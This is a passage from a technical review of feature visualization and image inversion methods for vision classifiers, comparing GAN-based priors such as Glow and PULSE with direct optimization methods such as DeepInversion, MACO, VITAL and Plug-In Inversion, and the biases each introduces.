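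Asim and colleagues trained Glow and DCGAN on the same collection, CelebA, and used 27,000 face photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. In their description, CelebA over-represents young people with light skin and without glasses or facial hair. The test was compressed sensing, in which a program has to recover an image x from a small number of measurements. Each measurement is a random weighted sum of all 12,288 values in the image. If A is the table of weights and y is the list of measurements, the program searches for a code z that minimizes

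‖A G(z) − y‖².

The measurements take the place of the target network. Unlike in most inversion problems, the researchers know both the function they are inverting and the image they should recover.

Asim and colleagues tested faces outside both generators' training distributions, using 2,500 measurements, about 20% of the number of image values. DCGAN could change a person's skin tone, gender or age, and it removed one man's glasses and beard. Glow recovered the faces of older people and people with darker skin, glasses, beards or unusual makeup. It also worked on animated characters and some natural images unrelated to faces.

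Glow did better than DCGAN even on CelebA faces that were not used in training. Its advantage in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, reached 15 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error about 32 times smaller. These averages come from only 12 test images. The gap suggests that the range of images DCGAN could produce was too narrow even for the kind of face it had learned from, and that an unrepresentative training set was not its only problem.

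More measurements cannot remove a representation error. Suppose that a generator produces only images of the form (a, 0), and the true image is (3, 4). Even with exact measurements of both pixels, the search can do no better than (3, 0), which has a squared error of 16. An invertible generator can reach (3, 4) exactly. Asim and colleagues prove more generally that a linear generator with k dimensions has a minimum expected error that no number of measurements can lower, whereas the error of an invertible linear generator can fall towards zero as the measurements increase.

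Further experiments used larger images and Progressive GAN, and tested the CelebA-trained models on faces from another collection, FFHQ. Glow's accuracy dropped only slightly on FFHQ, but it did no better there than Deep Decoder, a network that uses no training images and whose weights are fitted separately to each set of measurements. On CelebA faces, Glow's results had been sharper than Deep Decoder's, so Glow's training helped most with faces like those in its training collection.

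A generator with an unlimited range avoids range errors but can still make the other two kinds. Glow still has a prior, and the search began at the all-zero code, which favours images that the prior makes likely. In these tests, thousands of measurements limited how much the prior could add. Activation maximization constrains the image with only one neuron's activation, which leaves far more for the generator to fill in, so Glow's success may not carry over.

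Asim and colleagues point out that every undesirable image is also in Glow's range. For inversion, these would include the fooling images that a GAN's narrow range helps to exclude. Glow's output can also grow without limit on images to which it assigns very low probability. The search measures the probability of the code rather than the image, and a probable code can sometimes give an improbable image. Recovering one image of 128 by 128 pixels took about 11 minutes on a graphics processor.

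### PULSE and the white face of Barack Obama

A face-enlarging program made generator bias widely known in 2020. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, addressed the problem of turning a small, blurred face into a sharp one. Earlier programs learned to minimize pixel error, which blurred their results. PULSE searches StyleGAN's codes for a realistic face that matches the input after it is shrunk to the same size. It minimizes

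‖DS(G(z)) − input‖,

where DS is the shrinking operation. This is GAN-based inversion with a simple, fully known function in place of the target network.

PULSE also limits which codes the search can use. Random Gaussian codes with many entries almost always have nearly the same length, about 23 for 512 entries, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere. The usual penalty on a code's length pulls the search from this surface towards zero, where hardly any of the codes used in training lay. Menon and colleagues therefore keep the search on the sphere, which they say ensures realistic faces.

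Shrinking an image removes most of its information. At a scale factor of 32, each pixel of the input corresponds to 1,024 pixels of the output. Menon and colleagues show visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture, and note that any of them could have been the original. StyleGAN must supply the details that distinguish these faces, because the input doesn't contain them.

In June 2020, people found that PULSE turned a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Menon and colleagues responded by revising their paper to discuss the method's limitations and biases. They also added a model card, a short document describing how a model performs and where it has problems.

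The result could pass both of the program's tests because a face can look real and match the small picture while showing the wrong person. One output is not enough to identify the cause of the error. StyleGAN may have been unable to generate a closer likeness, or its prior may have made one unlikely. The input may also have left skin tone ambiguous, for example because dark skin in bright light and lighter skin in shadow can have the same average colour.

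The way a method selects an image may also contribute to the bias, along with the training data. Suppose 80% of the plausible faces that fit an input belong to one group and 20% to another. A method that samples these faces in proportion returns a face from the smaller group one time in five. A search that returns a single good match need not preserve this ratio, and it may return a face from the larger group every time.

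*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) compares PULSE with posterior sampling, which draws images in proportion to how probable they are given the input. In one test with cats and dogs, PULSE got nearly all the cats and a few of the dogs wrong, and in another it got nearly all the dogs and none of the cats wrong. Posterior sampling's errors were relatively balanced in both. When the input was a single pixel, which contains practically no information, posterior sampling guessed at random, but PULSE still favoured the majority.

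So the search itself can exaggerate an imbalance in the training data. The same could happen in activation maximization, because DGN-AM and the StyleGAN2 method also return one image per search. If a neuron responds equally to a common and a rare kind of object, the rare kind may never appear.

### The objection to learned priors

Before most of this evidence existed, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) raised the general objection in *Feature Visualization* that a viewer may be unable to tell the network's contribution to an image from that of a learned prior. They arrange methods by how strongly they restrict the image, from unrestricted search to selecting real photographs from a dataset. Learned priors, including DGN-AM and PPGN, are close to the photographs and give the most photorealistic results.

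The objection follows from their reason for optimizing images. A photograph of a bird on a branch can leave unclear which of the two activated a neuron. Computing an image from scratch can separate them, because nothing in the objective favors features that do not raise the activation. A learned prior also favors features that tend to appear alongside the ones that do. The more accurately the prior models real photographs, the more of their correlations it brings back, and Olah and colleagues warn that strong regularization risks "misleading correlations". In the second example above, a correlation of 0.9 made an irrelevant pixel nearly as bright as the relevant one.

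This problem would remain even with a perfect prior. Olah and colleagues note that combining a prior with the probability of a class gives a generative model of that class. By Bayes' rule, p(x) × p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c), the distribution of images in class c. If the prior matches real photographs and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the method produces ordinary photographs of the class. Two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to all natural images would then produce the same pictures, even if one recognizes lawn mowers by their blades and the other by their handles. The classifiers would differ only on unusual images, such as a mower without a handle, which the prior suppresses.

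There is also a reason to accept some of these correlations. Olah and colleagues say that weakly restricted pictures avoid misleading correlations but are "less connected to real use", and a classifier in normal use receives photographs in which mowers stand on grass. A picture with grass may be adequate for predicting how the classifier behaves on such photographs, but it is a poor guide to whether the classifier would still recognize a mower on concrete.

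Olah and colleagues made their own pictures with weaker, hand-written restrictions instead of a generator, but even these restrictions could add content. When they rewarded a set of pictures of the same neuron for being different from one another, unrelated details such as eyes sometimes appeared.

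## Direct inversion by gradient descent on pixels

The main methods of direct inversion all fit one loop:

```
u = random noise
repeat:
    x = E(u)                  # turn the adjustable numbers into an image
    t = random transformation # for example a small shift, or nothing
    L = mismatch(Φ(t(x)), wanted response) + λ · penalty(x)
    g = gradient of L with respect to u
    u = u − step size · g
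return E(u)
```

In the simplest version, u is the list of pixel values, the encoding E leaves it unchanged, and there is no transformation. For activation maximization, the mismatch is the negative of the chosen activation. Researchers have improved the pictures by changing the penalty, the transformation, E or the mismatch. E is a fixed formula in direct inversion and a trained generator in GAN-based inversion.

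### Feature distance, norm penalty and total variation

In their 2014 work on feature inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi minimized

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ|xᵢ|⁶ + λ₂ TV(x).

Φ₀ denotes the activations recorded from the original photograph, and the constant σ scales x to match natural images. Minimizing the first term, the feature distance, brings the image's activations closer to Φ₀.

The second term, the norm penalty, keeps pixel values within a normal range. The values are differences from the average image, so zero is neutral. The term raises each value to the sixth power, so doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64. It therefore penalizes extreme values heavily and ordinary ones only slightly.

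The third term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ [(right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²]^(β/2).

If β = 1, the penalty for a row of pixels that rises from 0 to 10 is 10, whether it rises in one jump or in ten equal steps, so sharp edges are penalized no more than gradual ones. But many networks sample the image at intervals, and with β = 1 the reconstructions had isolated spikes at the sampled positions. If β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and still 10 for the ten steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi used β = 2, which removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

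They also used momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running sum of recent gradients, each weighted 0.9 times as much as the one after it. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, and those that alternate in direction largely cancel.

To see how strong the total variation penalty should be, they inverted 100 photographs at three strengths. The error below is the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

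| Weight of total variation | Error, first layer | Error, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 40.8% | 8.5% |

If the total variation penalty is too weak, reconstructions from deep layers match the activations very accurately but barely resemble natural images, because static fits the activations just as well. Too strong a penalty blurs fine detail, which greatly increases the error in the first layer, where the activations record that detail. In the last layer, making the penalty 100 times stronger increases the error by only 3.2 percentage points, so the activations there hardly determine the fine detail, which depends mostly on the penalty.

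Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the penalty weights partly by eye, to get visually meaningful images. They used 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. They took the lack of detail in the deepest reconstructions to mean that the network keeps only a sketch of the object. Some of that smoothness may instead come from the stronger penalty.

### Shifts, growing resolution and Fourier coefficients

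Total variation penalties and blurring suppress static, but they also suppress real edges. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues trace part of the static to layers that skip or pool pixels, because backpropagation through them leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They do not claim to fully understand what causes the static. Later methods try to remove it without penalizing every sharp detail.

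**Random shifts** move the image by a few pixels in a random direction before each step, so over many steps the search maximizes the neuron's average activation across positions. This favors features such as an ear or a wheel, which activate the neuron at every position, over static that activates it only when its pixels line up with the network's sampling grid. Olah and colleagues credit the technique to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015).

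*Feature Visualization* used a longer procedure to produce its images. At each of 2,560 steps, the program padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Ghiasi and colleagues' Plug-In Inversion also relies on such transformations.

*Inceptionism* also introduced working at several scales. One common form optimizes a small image, enlarges the result and continues optimizing at the larger size. Large shapes form first because a small image has no room for fine detail.

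Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies forming broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies forming fine detail. Olah and colleagues adjusted the coefficients of these waves, called Fourier coefficients, instead of the pixels, and scaled them so that all frequencies had equal energy. They made a similar correction for colours, which tend to vary together in photographs.

The scaling changes the direction of each step. If W is the fixed matrix that maps the scaled coefficients to pixels, a small step moves the image by η W Wᵀ g, where η is the step size and g is the gradient with respect to the pixels. A linear generator would have the same effect. The scaling follows natural images, in which a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With plain gradient ascent, a wave of ten times the frequency therefore grows about 100 times more slowly in response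 to the same gradient. Unlike DGN-AM's generator, W can produce every image, so static can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

In theory, this re-encoding changes the path of the search but not which images score best. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it also acts as a regularizer. The pictures kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the searches were only slow. But the re-encoding also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regularizer was off. In practice a search stops long before it converges, so a different path can change the picture much as a penalty would.

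### Target networks trained to resist adversarial changes

Another way to reduce static is to change the target network. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep the right label when an image contains small changes designed to mislead it. High-frequency patterns appear less often in pictures from these robust networks, according to the review of earlier work in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023).

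This suggests that much of the static consists of patterns that ordinary classifiers really respond to, and is not just a flaw in the search. A robust network is less sensitive to fine patterns, so its gradient contains less of them and the picture needs less help from a prior. However, the picture doesn't show what an ordinary classifier responds to, because robust training changed the behaviour that produced the static.

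### DeepInversion: statistics stored in the target network

A penalty on neighbouring pixels contains no information about what objects look like. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepInversion, a method that gets a richer prior from the target network's batch normalization layers, which many convolutional networks contain.

During training, a batch normalization layer rescales each channel using the mean and variance of its activations over the current batch of photographs. It also keeps running averages of these means and variances for use after training. DeepInversion adds a penalty for departing from the stored values:

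R(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖.

For each layer l, μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the channel means and variances over a batch of generated images, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored values. The full objective adds this penalty to a classification loss, total variation and a penalty on the squared pixel values. In the main ImageNet experiments, the program optimized each batch of 1,216 images together for 20,000 steps, which took about two hours on eight GPUs. A later version ran 2,000 steps at 112 by 112 pixels and 1,000 more at 224 by 224, which cut the computing time by a factor of 10.7.

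Yin and colleagues compared DeepInversion, which includes the new penalty, with DeepDream, their name for the same kind of search with only the total variation and pixel-value penalties. They inverted a ResNet-50 and tested the images on another classifier, VGG-11, which assigned the intended class to 80.1% of the DeepInversion images and 6.7% of the DeepDream images.

"Dreaming to Distill" reported the inception score, which is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. DeepInversion scored 60.6 and DeepDream 6.2. Among GANs, SAGAN scored 52.5 and BigGAN at least 178. The image sizes differed, and a score that depends on a classifier may favour images optimized for a classifier.

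Yin and colleagues wanted images for training new networks when the original photographs are unavailable, so the images can be judged by how accurate those networks are rather than by appearance. A new ResNet-50, trained only on 140,000 DeepInversion images and the original network's outputs for them, reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs, compared with 77.3% for the original. With shorter training, DeepInversion images led to 68.0% accuracy, while 215,000 BigGAN images led to 64.0%, even though the BigGAN images were more realistic.

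### A prior from the target network's training data

DeepInversion needs no photographs when it runs, but the stored means and variances summarise the photographs used to train the target network. The penalty therefore favours images that resemble the training collection as a whole, including features that do not affect the chosen class. Suppose one channel responds to grass, which is common in ImageNet. In a batch of images without grass, that channel's mean would fall below the stored mean, so adding grass would reduce the penalty even if none of the chosen classes depends on it.

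The DeepInversion images have plausible backgrounds, such as clouds around a balloon, water around a catamaran and forest below a volcano. The classifier may use these backgrounds to recognize the class, or they may come from the penalty. Yin and colleagues noticed that colours and backgrounds were often similar across images. They suggest this could reflect the features the classifier uses to tell classes apart, or result from starting every search with the same kind of noise.

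The prior is still much less detailed than a generator. It stores only a mean and a variance per channel, and nothing directly about which channels are active together. For instance, a batch of two images where two channels have activations (1, 1) and (0, 0) has the same means and variances as one where they have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the statistics of deeper layers, whose channels respond to combinations of earlier ones, can differ between the two batches.

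The method fails on networks without batch normalization because they have no stored statistics to match. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes a new mean and variance from each token and stores neither. A researcher could collect similar statistics by running photographs through the network, but someone would then have to choose the photographs.

### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

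Images made by inverting a vision transformer still contained noise when gradient descent adjusted Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. Fel and colleagues averaged the frequency spectra of such images over all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found much more high-frequency energy than in real photographs. They did not see this in images from older networks such as VGG.

Their method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), gives the search no control over how much of each frequency the image contains. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO produces the image

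x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns waves into pixels, r is the list of average magnitudes in ImageNet photographs, and φ is the list of phases. The search changes only φ. Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The constraint replaces penalties and halves the number of values to optimize. The only transformations are random crops and added noise.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how close the pictures are to photographs, with lower values meaning closer. It uses the same formula that Bau and colleagues applied to object counts, but applies it to a classifier's activations. MACO's FID was only 2% to 8% lower than the Fourier method's on three target networks. The difference was much larger when six other classifiers labelled the pictures. They recognized the intended class in 48% to 84% of the pictures MACO made from a vision transformer,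 against 25% to 62% for the Fourier method.

Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to predict the behaviour of output neurons. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would activate the neuron more. People who had seen MACO pictures did significantly better than those who had seen Fourier pictures. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from people who had seen neither kind.

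Removing the crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less realistic, worsening the FID from 208 to 325. MACO's constraint can also be too restrictive. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tested it on a related task, changing a real photograph to strengthen a feature. Fixing the magnitudes to those of the photograph gave slightly noisier results with less contrast than using ordinary Fourier coefficients.

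### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

MACO's pictures still often repeat the same fragment many times. A neuron that responds to eyes may respond more to ten eyes than to two, so maximizing its activation encourages repetition. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) therefore optimizes the image so that its activations in earlier layers follow the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. The references are random training photographs of the class when visualizing a class, and the image patches that activate the neuron most when visualizing a hidden neuron.

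The program compares distributions by sorting the activations. Suppose a channel has activations 5, 9 and 1 at three positions in the generated image, and its sorted values in the references average 0, 2 and 4. The largest generated value, 9, gets the target 4, the middle value gets 2 and the smallest gets 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (3² + 5² + 1²)/3, or about 11.7. This comparison ignores where the activations occur, but the loss rises if the generated image has ten strong responses and the references have only two.

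For hidden neurons, matching activations alone would copy irrelevant content. For example, photographs that activate a beak detector often contain grass, which also affects the activations being matched. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each activation contributes to the chosen neuron, and multiplies the activation by that estimate. How well this removes the grass depends on how accurate the estimates are.

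Görgün and colleagues compared four methods on class pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the target network assigned to the intended class, the FID, and the percentage recognized by CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions. The first three columns of numbers are for ResNet-50, and the last is for ViT-L-16, a vision transformer.

| Images | Target network | FID | CLIP | CLIP, ViT-L-16 |
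|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% | does not apply |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% | 64.8% |

The MACO figures are far worse than those in the original MACO paper, where other classifiers recognized most of the pictures. The two papers used different target networks, image sizes and evaluators. Their FID values also come from different activations, so they cannot be compared. In this table, FID favours DeepInversion and VITAL because both are designed to match feature statistics.

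In a study, 58 people gave VITAL's pictures much better ratings and described them in words closer to the correct class name. But VITAL had trouble with complex spatial arrangements, and its pictures are not photorealistic. Görgün and colleagues compare some of them to paintings by Édouard Manet.

These results are better evidence of recognizability than of faithfulness. VITAL's basic objective for classes includes the activations of earlier layers but not the class score. Scrambling the final layer's weights would change the classifier's outputs but not VITAL's target, because the references come from the dataset's labels. The version with relevance estimates does depend on those weights.

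### Direct Ascent Synthesis: a sum of resolutions

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use no reference images and no stored statistics. They write the image as a sum of components of every size from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

Pᵣ is the component with r by r pixels, "resize" enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the result within the range of valid pixel values. This method optimizes all the components together, unlike methods that gradually increase the resolution. Every component can change the overall brightness, but only the finest ones can change a single pixel, so broad structure develops faster than pixel-level noise.

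The target network is CLIP, and the search maximizes the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a text prompt. Each of the 100 steps uses 32 copies of the image, randomly shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise. The gradient is averaged over these copies and usually over three CLIP models. The search takes seconds on one GPU.

In an example that tested the method with parts removed, optimizing plain pixels produced static. Using transformations and several models produced some structure, and adding the sum of resolutions produced a coherent picture. As evidence of realism, Fort and Whitaker give example pictures and a frequency spectrum like that of natural images, but no realism score. They say that quality varies across runs and prompts, and that some CLIP models work poorly for no obvious reason.

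Some of their choices make the pictures less suitable as evidence about CLIP. An average over three models may not show what any one of them responds to. Extra prompts improved the style and discouraged written words, which otherwise tend to appear in images made with CLIP. The words make a picture less attractive, but removing them hides something true about CLIP.

### How much of the quality gap remains

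Direct inversion has made more progress in recognizability than in realism. CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50 classes almost as often as real photographs, and its pictures of ViT-L-16 classes slightly more often. For DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32, the recognition rate was 10 to 12 percentage points lower than for photographs. None of these methods reliably produces images that pass for photographs, whereas the StyleGAN2 search did so for faces.

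No single number measures the remaining gap in image quality between direct and GAN-based inversion. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark because these would inevitably score better on realism. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL only with other direct methods. The GANs in the DeepInversion comparison generated images without inverting a classifier.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still chose the 2017 Fourier method, MACO and VITAL to represent activation maximization. They argue that such methods suffer from regularization artifacts, and that the most probable image under a prior can be unlike typical images from that prior. For example, an image of one uniform colour has the lowest total variation penalty, but hardly any photographs look like that.

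### Is direct inversion unbiased?

Direct inversion avoids generator bias, but the picture still depends on the penalty, the encoding and the stopping point. Fel and colleagues leave out these choices when they call visualizations made with frequency penalties or transformations faithful because they "only depend on the model under study". A two-pixel network is enough to show how these choices affect the picture.

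Take again the score s = 2a, which ignores pixel b. A correct picture would leave b at its average, zero.

| Method | Picture (a, b) |
|---|---|
| Maximize 2a − ½(a² + b²) | (2, 0) |
| Also subtract ½(a − b)², a smoothness penalty | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Sum of resolutions: a = p + q, b = p + r | b rises half as fast as a |
| Fixed magnitudes: \|a + b\| = 3 and \|a − b\| = 1 | (2, 1) |

The smoothness penalty grows as b moves away from a. It has the same effect here as a Gaussian prior with a correlation of 0.5 between the pixels. In the sum of resolutions, the gradient raises the shared component p, which brightens both pixels. Fixed magnitudes, as in MACO, allow only four images, (2, 1), (1, 2) and their negatives, and b is not zero in any of them. This is a range error, so direct inversion can also exclude the right picture.

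Hand-written penalties usually bias an image's smoothness, colour or scale. A total variation penalty can blur a lawn mower into its surroundings, but it cannot add a lawn the way a generator can. DeepInversion and VITAL fall between hand-written penalties and generators because they use statistics from photographs, and these statistics can favour whatever the photographs often contain. To see a hand-written penalty's effect, a researcher can weaken it and run the search again.

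The hardest cases are networks that rely on unnatural features. Fel and colleagues point out that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. For example, if a classifier recognizes a class by a faint high-frequency watermark, penalizing total variation, slowing changes to high frequencies and fixing the spectrum's magnitudes would all tend to hide it.

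## Synthesizing preferred images for vision transformers

Researchers developed most direct methods for convolutional networks, and some of them fail or produce poor images on vision transformers. When Ghiasi and colleagues published Plug-In Inversion, they knew of no earlier method that had successfully inverted a transformer trained on ImageNet. Plug-In Inversion is also direct, but it needs new assumptions to replace those that no longer work.

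### What stops working

DeepInversion's penalty requires stored batch normalization statistics, which most transformers do not have. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for medical images, instead runs the whole training set through the finished transformer once and records the means and variances of its tokens. It computes these across images but separately for each position, so the resulting prior also includes where things usually appear. This requires the training images, so it cannot be done for a downloaded model whose training set is private.

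The division into patches causes a different problem. ViT B-32, a common transformer, cuts an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each patch contains 3,072 numbers, which a linear map turns into a token of 768 numbers. A patch can therefore change in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing its token or anything the network computes from it. The gradient has no component in these directions, so plain gradient ascent never removes the noise that the starting image has in them. Random shifts help because they move the patch borders between steps, so a change that had no effect at one step may have an effect at the next. A smoothness penalty also removes some of this noise. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the patch and the token both have 768 numbers, so the map need not discard anything.

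Search methods also tend to scatter content across the image. The problem predates transformers, and Ghiasi and colleagues demonstrate it on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. When they searched for an image of a terrier without restricting its position, most of the recognizable parts drifted to the edges. Görgün and colleagues found that most earlier methods struggled to produce interpretable images for more complex architectures, including transformers.

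Researchers could try to fix these problems with stronger penalties, but the best penalty weights vary widely between architectures and training sets, so they would have to be retuned for every target network, usually by looking at the images.

### Plug-In Inversion step by step

Plug-In Inversion has no penalties. It controls the search by changing the image's size and colours while the search is running.

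**Centering** begins with a small square in the middle of the image and repeatedly adds a border of random noise, which the search then optimizes together with the middle. **Zoom** is the familiar multi-scale search, which starts with a small image and repeatedly enlarges it. The final method combines the two in 7 stages of 400 steps each. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it proceeds as follows:

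1. Start with a square of 28 by 28 pixels of random noise.
2. Enlarge it to 42 by 42 and add 7 pixels of noise on each side, which gives 56 by 56.
3. Optimize all of these pixels for 400 steps.
4. Enlarge the result to 70 by 70, add noise to reach 84 by 84, and optimize again.
5. Continue in the same way until the seventh stage, which optimizes the full image.

By the end, the original square has grown to about 88 pixels across.

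The third component, **ColorShift**, changes the colours at every step:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ.

The program draws a separate μ and σ for each of the three colour channels. μ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and σ is e raised to a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, so it lies between about 0.37 and 2.72. With σ = 2 and μ = 0.5, a red value of 0.4 becomes 0.3.

ColorShift moves the image away from natural colours. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that natural colours and textures can otherwise earn a high class score without a recognizable object, and that ColorShift forces the search to find more meaningful content. In their tests on the robust ResNet-50, ColorShift removed the usual trade-off between noise and blur. The strength of the total variation penalty hardly mattered, and the search worked even without the penalty.

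**Ensembling** applies several ColorShifts to the same image and averages the classification loss over the copies. Plug-In Inversion uses up to 32. Larger ensembles improved the pictures only slightly, and even one or two copies gave satisfactory results, which is useful because transformers need a lot of memory. Plug-In Inversion also shifts the image randomly before each step.

Ghiasi and colleagues chose the settings on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of other networks. These included transformers and networks such as ResMLP, which also cut the image into patches but combine them using fixed learned weights instead of attention. Using the same settings makes pictures from different networks easier to compare, because differences between them cannot come from tuning.

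The method still has a prior. Centering favours a single object in the middle, as in many photographs, even if the network responds just as strongly to objects at the edges. ColorShift favours content that the network responds to in many colours, so if a network recognized fire engines mainly by their red paint, the image would probably understate how much the colour matters.

### The comparison with DeepDream

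Ghiasi and colleagues compared Plug-In Inversion with DeepDream, which here means DeepInversion without its batch normalization penalty. They used each method to make one image per ImageNet class, then classified the images with various other networks. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose intended class got the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose intended class was among the five highest.

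| Target network | Method | Inception score | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 28.17 | 77.0% | 89.5% |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 2.72 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| ResMLP 36 | Plug-In Inversion | 6.79 | 49.2% | 62.0% |
| ResMLP 36 | DeepDream | 3.27 | 51.3% | 61.3% |

For ViT B-32, every other network recognized more of the Plug-In images than the DeepDream images. For ResMLP 36, most networks also did better on the Plug-In images, but a few did so much better on the DeepDream images that the averages were nearly equal. One set of settings can therefore run on many architectures but work better on some than on others. DeepDream's results also depend on its penalty weights, so the choice of weights may explain part of its deficit on ViT B-32.

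These scores do not measure faithfulness. ViT B-32 classified every image from both methods correctly, so the two sets differ only in how other networks respond to them. An image that showed a peculiarity of ViT B-32 would probably lower the other networks' accuracy, even though an investigator might want to find that peculiarity. A feature that many ImageNet classifiers share would raise their accuracy, whether or not it is a sensible way to recognize the object.

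The scores do not measure realism either. Plug-In images had the higher inception scores even though their colours are clearly unnatural. The experiment also used only one image per class, so it does not measure variety within a class.

The two approaches can be combined for convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues started DeepInversion from Plug-In images of a ResNet-50, and the results largely kept the spatial structure of those images while gaining more natural colours and textures.

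### Which units give readable pictures?

Class inversion concerns a transformer's output. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues visualized units inside transformers in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022). They worked mostly with ViT-B16, which has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers.

In self-attention, each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. The match between one token's query and a second token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU to each, and reduces the result to 768 again. GELU is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

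To visualize one entry of these vectors, the program maximizes that entry's sum over all patches. It uses a weak total variation penalty, random shifts, ColorShift, and noise that fades out over the 400 steps. Each search takes at most 90 seconds.

Searching for preferred images of keys, queries and values produced uninterpretable pictures full of high-frequency patterns, and those from early and deep layers looked much alike. The same search produced interpretable pictures for the 3,072 entries of the feed-forward layer. Early layers showed edges and textures, and deeper ones showed parts of objects and then whole objects, as in convolutional networks.

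Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that a transformer has to represent more than 768 features with only 768 numbers, so each number takes part in several unrelated features and maximizing it produces a jumbled image. Under this hypothesis, the feed-forward layer can keep features more separate because it has four times as many numbers. Some of their other results fit this explanation. The inputs to the attention layers gave roughly interpretable images in early layers, where there may be fewer features to represent, but not in deeper ones.

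The transformer's design suggests another possible reason. The match between a query and a key is a dot product, which stays the same if both vectors rotate together. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 0) have a dot product of 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41), whose dot product is still 2. The network could therefore store the same information along different axes, so a single entry of a query or key need not mean anything on its own. In the feed-forward layer, however, GELU acts on each entry separately, so rotating the entries would change the network's output. The experiment cannot show whether the extra width or this difference made the pictures readable.

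An unreadable picture may be an accurate result for a unit that represents nothing in particular. A GAN-based search would probably return a realistic object for the same unit, and a viewer might then give the unit a meaning it does not have. This is an inference, because Ghiasi and colleagues did not use a generator. Direct searches also need care. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one framework to hidden layers of both convolutional networks and transformers, and also uses activation maximization to create adversarial examples, which are images designed to mislead the network.

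### Checking the pictures against photographs

Ghiasi and colleagues placed each synthesized image beside the ImageNet photographs that most activated the same unit, with a map of the patches where the unit was active. One image from layer 5 looked like gravel. The photograph that most activated that unit showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the map showed that the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard, which would have been unclear from the photograph alone.

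The photographs can also show when a synthesized picture makes a unit appear too specific, which can happen even when a direct search finds a typical example of what the unit responds to. For one unit in a transformer trained with CLIP, the synthesized picture showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed many copies of various objects. This suggests that the unit responds to repetition and that people are only one example. Another unit's picture showed what look like skulls and tombstones, while its photographs also included zombies and bloody weapons.

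Backgrounds are harder to interpret. Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that pictures made from transformers had better backgrounds than those made from convolutional networks, so they tested how well both could classify photographs with the main object covered. Top-5 accuracy was 31.59% for ViT-B16 and 18.69% for ResNet-50. When the background was covered instead, accuracy was 95.64% for ViT-B16 and 89.69% for ResNet-50. The rectangles that marked the objects were imprecise, but the results suggest that transformers can get useful information from backgrounds. Grass in a direct inversion of a transformer may therefore be something the network responds to.

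Removing fine detail from photographs reduced the accuracy of ResNets much more than that of transformers, yet Fel and colleagues found unusually strong high frequencies in direct inversions of a transformer. Both findings can be true, because a network may recognize an ordinary photograph without fine detail, while an optimized pattern of fine detail still raises the network's score.

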